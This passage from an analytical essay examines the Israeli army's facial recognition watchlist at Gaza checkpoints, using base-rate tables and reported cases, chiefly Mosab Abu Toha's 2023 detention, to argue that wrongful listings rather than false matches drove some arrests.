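These results do not give an error rate for Gaza. The army began using Corsight's software in late 2023 and valued it because it could be customised, so the army was probably not running the version that British researchers tested in 2025. Nobody has disclosed the threshold, the length of the watchlist or the quality of its pictures, and the army has not released a count of errors. The British tests do not measure the accuracy of Google Photos or Amazon's Rekognition.

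The people in the test also differed from those in Gaza. The laboratory reported separate rates for Asian, Black and white people, but none for Arabs. It also balanced its watchlist, so that each combination of sex and ethnic group made up about a sixth of the images. Software mostly confuses people who look alike, so perhaps only that sixth was likely to produce false matches for any one volunteer. A watchlist in Gaza would consist largely of Palestinian men, and the cameras would compare other Palestinian men with it. If all false matches occurred within such groups, a list of the same length could produce up to six times as many false matches for these men. Brothers and cousins of listed men would further increase the number.

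British police guidance suggests that a system should falsely flag fewer than one in 1,000 people who are not on the watchlist. The UN estimated that 10,000 people moved south through the Gaza checkpoints on 18 November 2023. A system meeting that standard could produce up to ten false alerts on such a day. In Essex, an officer compares the two pictures before anyone approaches the person, and then checks the person's identity. The Israeli army has not said whether its soldiers did the same.

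### How many alerts are wrong

The false-match rate is the share of unlisted people whom the system flags. A soldier looking at an alert needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that this particular alert is wrong. That depends heavily on how many listed people are in the crowd. If *q* is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *t* the rate at which the software recognises them and *f* the false-match rate, then

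share of alerts that are false = (1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + qt]

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for Gaza. They assume that 100,000 people pass a camera whose watchlist holds 18,000 images. The first two rows use the laboratory's rates at threshold 55. The other two assume that the software recognises half of the listed people, as in Chelmsford, and makes ten times as many false matches as in the laboratory.

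| Listed people in the crowd | Recognition rate | False-match rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 89% | 0.017% | 445 | 17 | 4% |
| 20 | 89% | 0.017% | 18 | 17 | about half |
| 500 | 50% | 0.17% | 250 | 169 | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.17% | 10 | 170 | 94% |

The software is equally accurate in the first two rows. The alerts in the second row are less trustworthy only because fewer wanted people walked by. The tenfold increase in the lower rows is also plausible, since the laboratory measured 0.17% with its full list of 180,000 images.

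Matches can be this unreliable in real deployments. Independent reviewers could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct in live facial recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police, according to *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025). The force has used another company's software.

The programme in Gaza reportedly picked out "hundreds" of people. That figure could fit any row of the table or none, because nobody has published how many people the cameras scanned or how many of them were on the list. Hamas members who heard about the checkpoints had good reason to avoid that road, and the more of them who stayed away, the larger the share of alerts that were false matches.

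## How Mosab Abu Toha and others came to be detained

Mosab Abu Toha taught English in Gaza, founded its first English-language library and wrote about the war for the New Yorker. He described his detention publicly months before the Times disclosed the programme, and he told Frenkel he had not known that cameras were recording his face, so he had no reason to shape his story around facial recognition.

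### At the checkpoint

On 19 November 2023 Abu Toha set out for the Rafah crossing with his wife and three children, the youngest an American citizen. The family had been allowed to leave since 4 November. His *A Palestinian Poet's Perilous Journey Out of Gaza* gives the fullest account of what followed. On Salah ad-Din Road a soldier with a megaphone was calling people out of the line, seemingly at random, identifying them by what they wore or carried. When the soldier called for a young man with a black backpack and a red-haired boy, Abu Toha put down his son and joined a queue of kneeling men. About half an hour later he heard his full name, although he had not shown anyone his identity card.

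His wife, Maram, also said soldiers told him to "drop the kid", according to The Forward's *Palestinian poet who chronicled daily life in Gaza released after capture*. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *A Harrowing Detention in Gaza*, he recalled the soldier saying, "Look, don't show me your ID. Just look my way." The instruction makes sense if there was a camera near the soldier. Abu Toha had been holding up the family's travel documents with his son's passport on top, so it is unlikely that anyone read his name from a distance.

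Three intelligence officials told Frenkel that cameras scanned Abu Toha's face and that software then found him on a wanted list. Her article doesn't say whether this happened before the soldier called him out or while he was waiting on his knees. The match therefore either led soldiers to stop him or gave them a reason to keep him after they had picked him out by eye.

One detail supports the later scan. Abu Toha told Frenkel that he was sitting under a tent with several dozen men when he heard someone say the army had used a "new technology" on the group. He did not mention this in the essay or on the radio. In the essay, soldiers called his name before they handcuffed him, but in Frenkel's article they called it afterwards.

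### Interrogation and release

Soldiers made him strip, then tied his hands and blindfolded him. A man speaking English accused him of being a Hamas activist and said that Hamas members under arrest had named him. When Abu Toha asked for proof, the man slapped him and told him to prove that he was not in Hamas. Abu Toha said soldiers later kicked him in the stomach and face. They took him by truck to a detention centre in Be'er Sheva, in southern Israel.

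The next evening an officer Abu Toha calls Captain T. asked him what he knew about tunnels and ambushes, and took down the names and ages of his relatives. The captain said it might take several days to look into his answers. But while Abu Toha was waiting to go back to his enclosure, a soldier told him, "We are sorry about the mistake. You are going home." Someone else asked, "Isn't this the writer?" Soldiers drove him back to the checkpoint on 21 November. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Mosab Abu Toha* puts his time in custody at 54 hours.

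His wife had kept his phone and used it to alert friends abroad. By 20 November PEN International was demanding to know where he was and why the army was holding him, and his publisher, City Lights, was calling for his release, Publishers Weekly reported. The New Yorker's editor, David Remnick, told his staff the next day that two Israeli military officials had confirmed the release. Abu Toha credits this campaign. The timing supports him, since the several days the captain had mentioned became a few hours. Someone in the building also knew he was a writer. But he may have been released because the interrogation turned up nothing. The soldier who apologised did not explain what the mistake was, so he could have meant the list, the arrest or the detention of someone with influential friends.

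The military gave a different reason for the detention. In a statement printed most fully in The New York Sun's *Prominent Palestinian Poet Arrested, Questioned Following Contact With Terrorists at Gaza*, it said it had "intelligence indicating of a number of interactions between several civilians and terror organizations". It said soldiers had taken these civilians, including Abu Toha, for questioning and then released him. The statement calls him a civilian and does not mention a mistake or a camera. It is also hard to reconcile with the officers' account to Frenkel that his file contained no specific intelligence explaining a connection to Hamas. The interactions may have involved others in the group, or the army may have counted an unsupported accusation as intelligence.

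Abu Toha's own account is the main evidence that he was beaten. He posted about pain in his nose and teeth three days after his release, but a hospital could not give him his X-ray results because the doctor's computer was not working. The army told the New Yorker that it treats detainees in line with international standards. Other detainees have described similar violence. *Detention and alleged ill-treatment of detainees from Gaza during Israel-Hamas War* (2024), by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, records beatings at makeshift barracks in Israel. Detainees said the beatings grew worse before interrogations.

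### The wrong name on the list

The officers told Frenkel that someone in Beit Lahia, Abu Toha's home town, had named him as a Hamas operative. By their account, the software identified him correctly, but he should not have been on the list. The interrogator's remark about arrested Hamas members, which Abu Toha published almost three months before Frenkel's article, supports this account, although interrogators do bluff about what they know.

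Israel Hayom (2024) wrongly reported that the system had "mistakenly matched" Abu Toha's face to a list of wanted people, and attributed this to the Times's sources, who had said the opposite. L'Orient Today also wrongly called him "misidentified", but it correctly traced the problem to broad guidelines and unreliable information from Palestinian sources.

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse because the officer who spoke to Frenkel about errors used a term that could cover both. He described "false positives", in which someone was "mistakenly identified as being connected to Hamas". He probably meant false matches, since he was discussing how well Corsight's software worked. But a man whom the software recognises correctly has also been mistakenly identified as connected to Hamas if he was wrongly listed as a militant. The statement that the technology "wrongly flagged civilians as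 wanted Hamas militants" is ambiguous in the same way. Neither remark shows which error was more common.

The army might deny that the listing was an error. The officers said Israel searched for people whom prisoners had named because it hoped to get more intelligence from them, and someone can have useful information without belonging to Hamas. The military argues in IDF (2025), a statement on detainees in general, that a later release does not show a detention was unjustified, because soldiers must detain suspects to find out who is involved. That is a reasonable defence of a short interview, but a much weaker defence of taking a man to another country, blindfolded, because somebody gave his name.

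### How names reached the list

Frenkel reported that Israel asked Palestinian prisoners to name people in their communities who they believed were in Hamas. Former detainees have described such questioning elsewhere. A 34-year-old woman told UNRWA that the Israeli domestic security service showed her whole neighbourhood on a computer screen and asked her who each person was. When she did not recognise someone, a soldier threatened to bomb her home. The New Arab's *Released Palestinian prisoners from Gaza retell 'hellish' torture in Israeli prison* quotes a man who said that investigators asked him for the names of Hamas leaders and their relatives and neighbours, and that one investigator beat him with every answer.

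Neither account shows that the names went into the watchlist, but both help explain how a false accusation could end up there. Someone under that pressure has a reason to name anybody, and may guess, act on a grudge or try to protect someone else. One detention can also lead to others, because a prisoner may name a neighbour, whom a camera then finds and interrogators ask for more names. Captain T. asked Abu Toha about his family. A year later, in northern Gaza, Ishaaq al-Daour said that soldiers questioned people about relatives and neighbours after scanning them, according to Mondoweiss' *Witnesses say the Israeli army is using facial recognition technology* (2024).

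### What better software would change

The earlier illustrative example shows how much the list's accuracy matters. In its first row, 500 listed people pass the camera, and the software produces 445 correct alerts and 17 false matches. If one listing in five is wrong, 89 of the correct alerts would lead soldiers to an innocent person.

| Change to the system | Innocent people flagged through wrongful listing | Innocent people flagged through false matches |
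| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89 | 17 |
| Software makes no false matches | 89 | 0 |
| Software recognises every listed person | 100 | 17 |
| Half as many wrongful listings | about 45 | 17 |

Better matching would not help the 89 people who are wrongly listed but correctly matched, and software that missed nobody would flag 11 more of them. In this row, wrongful listings outnumber false matches if more than about one listing in 26 is wrong. With the poorer rates in the third row of the earlier table, false matches would outnumber wrongful listings among the correct alerts by 169 to 50.

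The one-in-five figure is an assumption, since nobody has published the real share. For comparison, Andersin's article for the Lieber Institute cites a reported error rate of ten per cent for the air-strike system Lavender, though nobody has shown that the checkpoint watchlist used Lavender's output. She also reports that the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative to include police and civil defence workers.

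Innocent people may also make up a larger share of those the cameras identify than of the list itself. Fighters had reason to stay off that road, while someone who did not know he was on a list would walk up to the soldiers holding a passport, as Abu Toha did. If one in five people on the list is innocent, and the innocent are four times as likely as the others to take that road, half of the people correctly matched to the list will be innocent.

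### The others

Frenkel writes that the programme picked out hundreds of people, but Abu Toha is the only one she names. Maram Abu Toha said soldiers took about 200 others from the line with Mosab, according to Diana Buttu, a Palestinian-Canadian lawyer quoted in TIME's *Gaza-Based Poet Mosab Abu Toha Was Afraid of Becoming a News Statistic*. If soldiers took that many in one day, and the programme had picked out only hundreds by the following March, many of those men were probably not on the watchlist.

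Israel was detaining people in Gaza on a much larger scale than the programme's figure suggests. By 4 April 2024 UNRWA had documented the release of 1,506 detainees through one crossing, although 326 of them were Gazan labourers who had been working in Israel. For the individual cases below, there is no public evidence of an alert, but they show the other ways in which people came to be held:

- Alaa Sarraj, a photographer, was fleeing south on Salah ad-Din Road when Israeli forces arrested him on 16 November 2023, three days before Abu Toha. They held him for 23 months, according to CPJ's *Alaa Sarraj*. RSF's *Journalists from Gaza treated inhumanely by Israeli army and Shin Bet* places the arrest at the Netzarim checkpoint and says he told the soldiers he was a journalist.
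- Ahmad Muhammad, a barber from Khan Younis, said a soldier at a checkpoint called him back in January 2024 by the colour of his shirt. Israel held him for a year, and he still does not know why, as +972 Magazine's *Israeli intelligence data* reported.
- Abeer Ghaban was arrested at a checkpoint in December 2023 because, she learned under interrogation, the army had confused her husband, a farmer, with a Hamas member of the same name. A soldier admitted the mistake after comparing photographs, but Israel kept her for six more weeks while her three children fended for themselves.
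- Fahamiya al-Khalidi, who was 82 and had Alzheimer's disease, spent six weeks in prison after soldiers arrested her at a school. The IDF says it had "specific intelligence concerning her personally", but that in light of her condition the detention was an error of judgment.

In Ghaban's case, the army made a third kind of error by attaching one man's record to another because their names matched. Comparing faces exposed the mistake. Al-Khalidi's case shows that when the military cites "intelligence" in its explanations, as it did for Abu Toha, that intelligence may be unreliable.

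The closest accounts of other arrests following a scan come from the Jabalia witnesses. Hiba al-Fram told Mondoweiss that people later said the two women she saw arrested were relatives of known members of armed factions. If that was the reason, the army was detaining people for their family ties, and even a perfectly accurate system would have identified them. Andersin mentions whistleblowers who said that biometric systems flagged civilians as wanted militants, leading to wrongful arrests and interrogations, but she does not name anyone affected. Frenkel and Odenheimer (2025) reported more broadly in *Israel’s A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* that the military's new AI tools had sometimes had fatal consequences.

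Figures for all detainees from Gaza cannot supply the watchlist's missing error rate, mainly because soldiers arrested many of them in mass round-ups, without looking for anyone in particular. +972 Magazine, working with the Israeli site Local Call and the Guardian, reported that by May 2025 Israel had held 6,000 people under its law on "unlawful combatants", which allows detention without charge. A classified military database from that month listed only 1,450 arrested fighters from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, or 24% of that number. The IDF replied that the 6,000 included people under temporary orders, whom it had not yet classified. It counted about 2,750 people under permanent orders and 1,050 whom it had returned in exchange for hostages. The 1,450 fighters would be 38% of those roughly 3,800 people. The IDF also says that some detainees took part in terrorism without belonging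 to a group.

### Whether the technology is to blame

One could argue that facial recognition was not at fault in Abu Toha's case, since it identified him correctly and a soldier with a printed list and his identity card would have reached the same result. An army can also arrest the wrong people without facial recognition. Soldiers detained Ghaban based on his name alone, and they carried out the round-ups without any list.

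The number of people on the road weakens this argument. OCHA estimated that 25,000 people moved south on 20 November 2023, the day after soldiers stopped Abu Toha, in the seven hours that the corridor was open, or about one person a second. Soldiers could not have looked up every card at that pace, so they would have had to search for a few people or check a sample. A commander with limited time would have had good reason to put the strongest cases first. With cameras, the army could look for everyone a prisoner had named, since each extra name added little work, and a single accusation could lead to an arrest at any checkpoint with a camera. If soldiers also tend not to question an alert, as Mahmoudi fears, a weak accusation may go unexamined until the interrogation.

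How far this applies to Abu Toha depends on when the camera scanned him. If soldiers had already picked him out by eye, he might have ended up in Be'er Sheva without any software. At least one other man from the same queue ended up there, a youth who cried that he was innocent and wanted to see his mother. Abu Toha does not indicate in his essay whether the youth was on a list.

The army could have kept its cameras and avoided this kind of arrest by requiring some evidence beyond one person's word before adding a face to the watchlist. By the officers' account, Abu Toha's file contained no such evidence. With this rule, the list would have been shorter, and the army might have missed some fighters whom only one prisoner had named.
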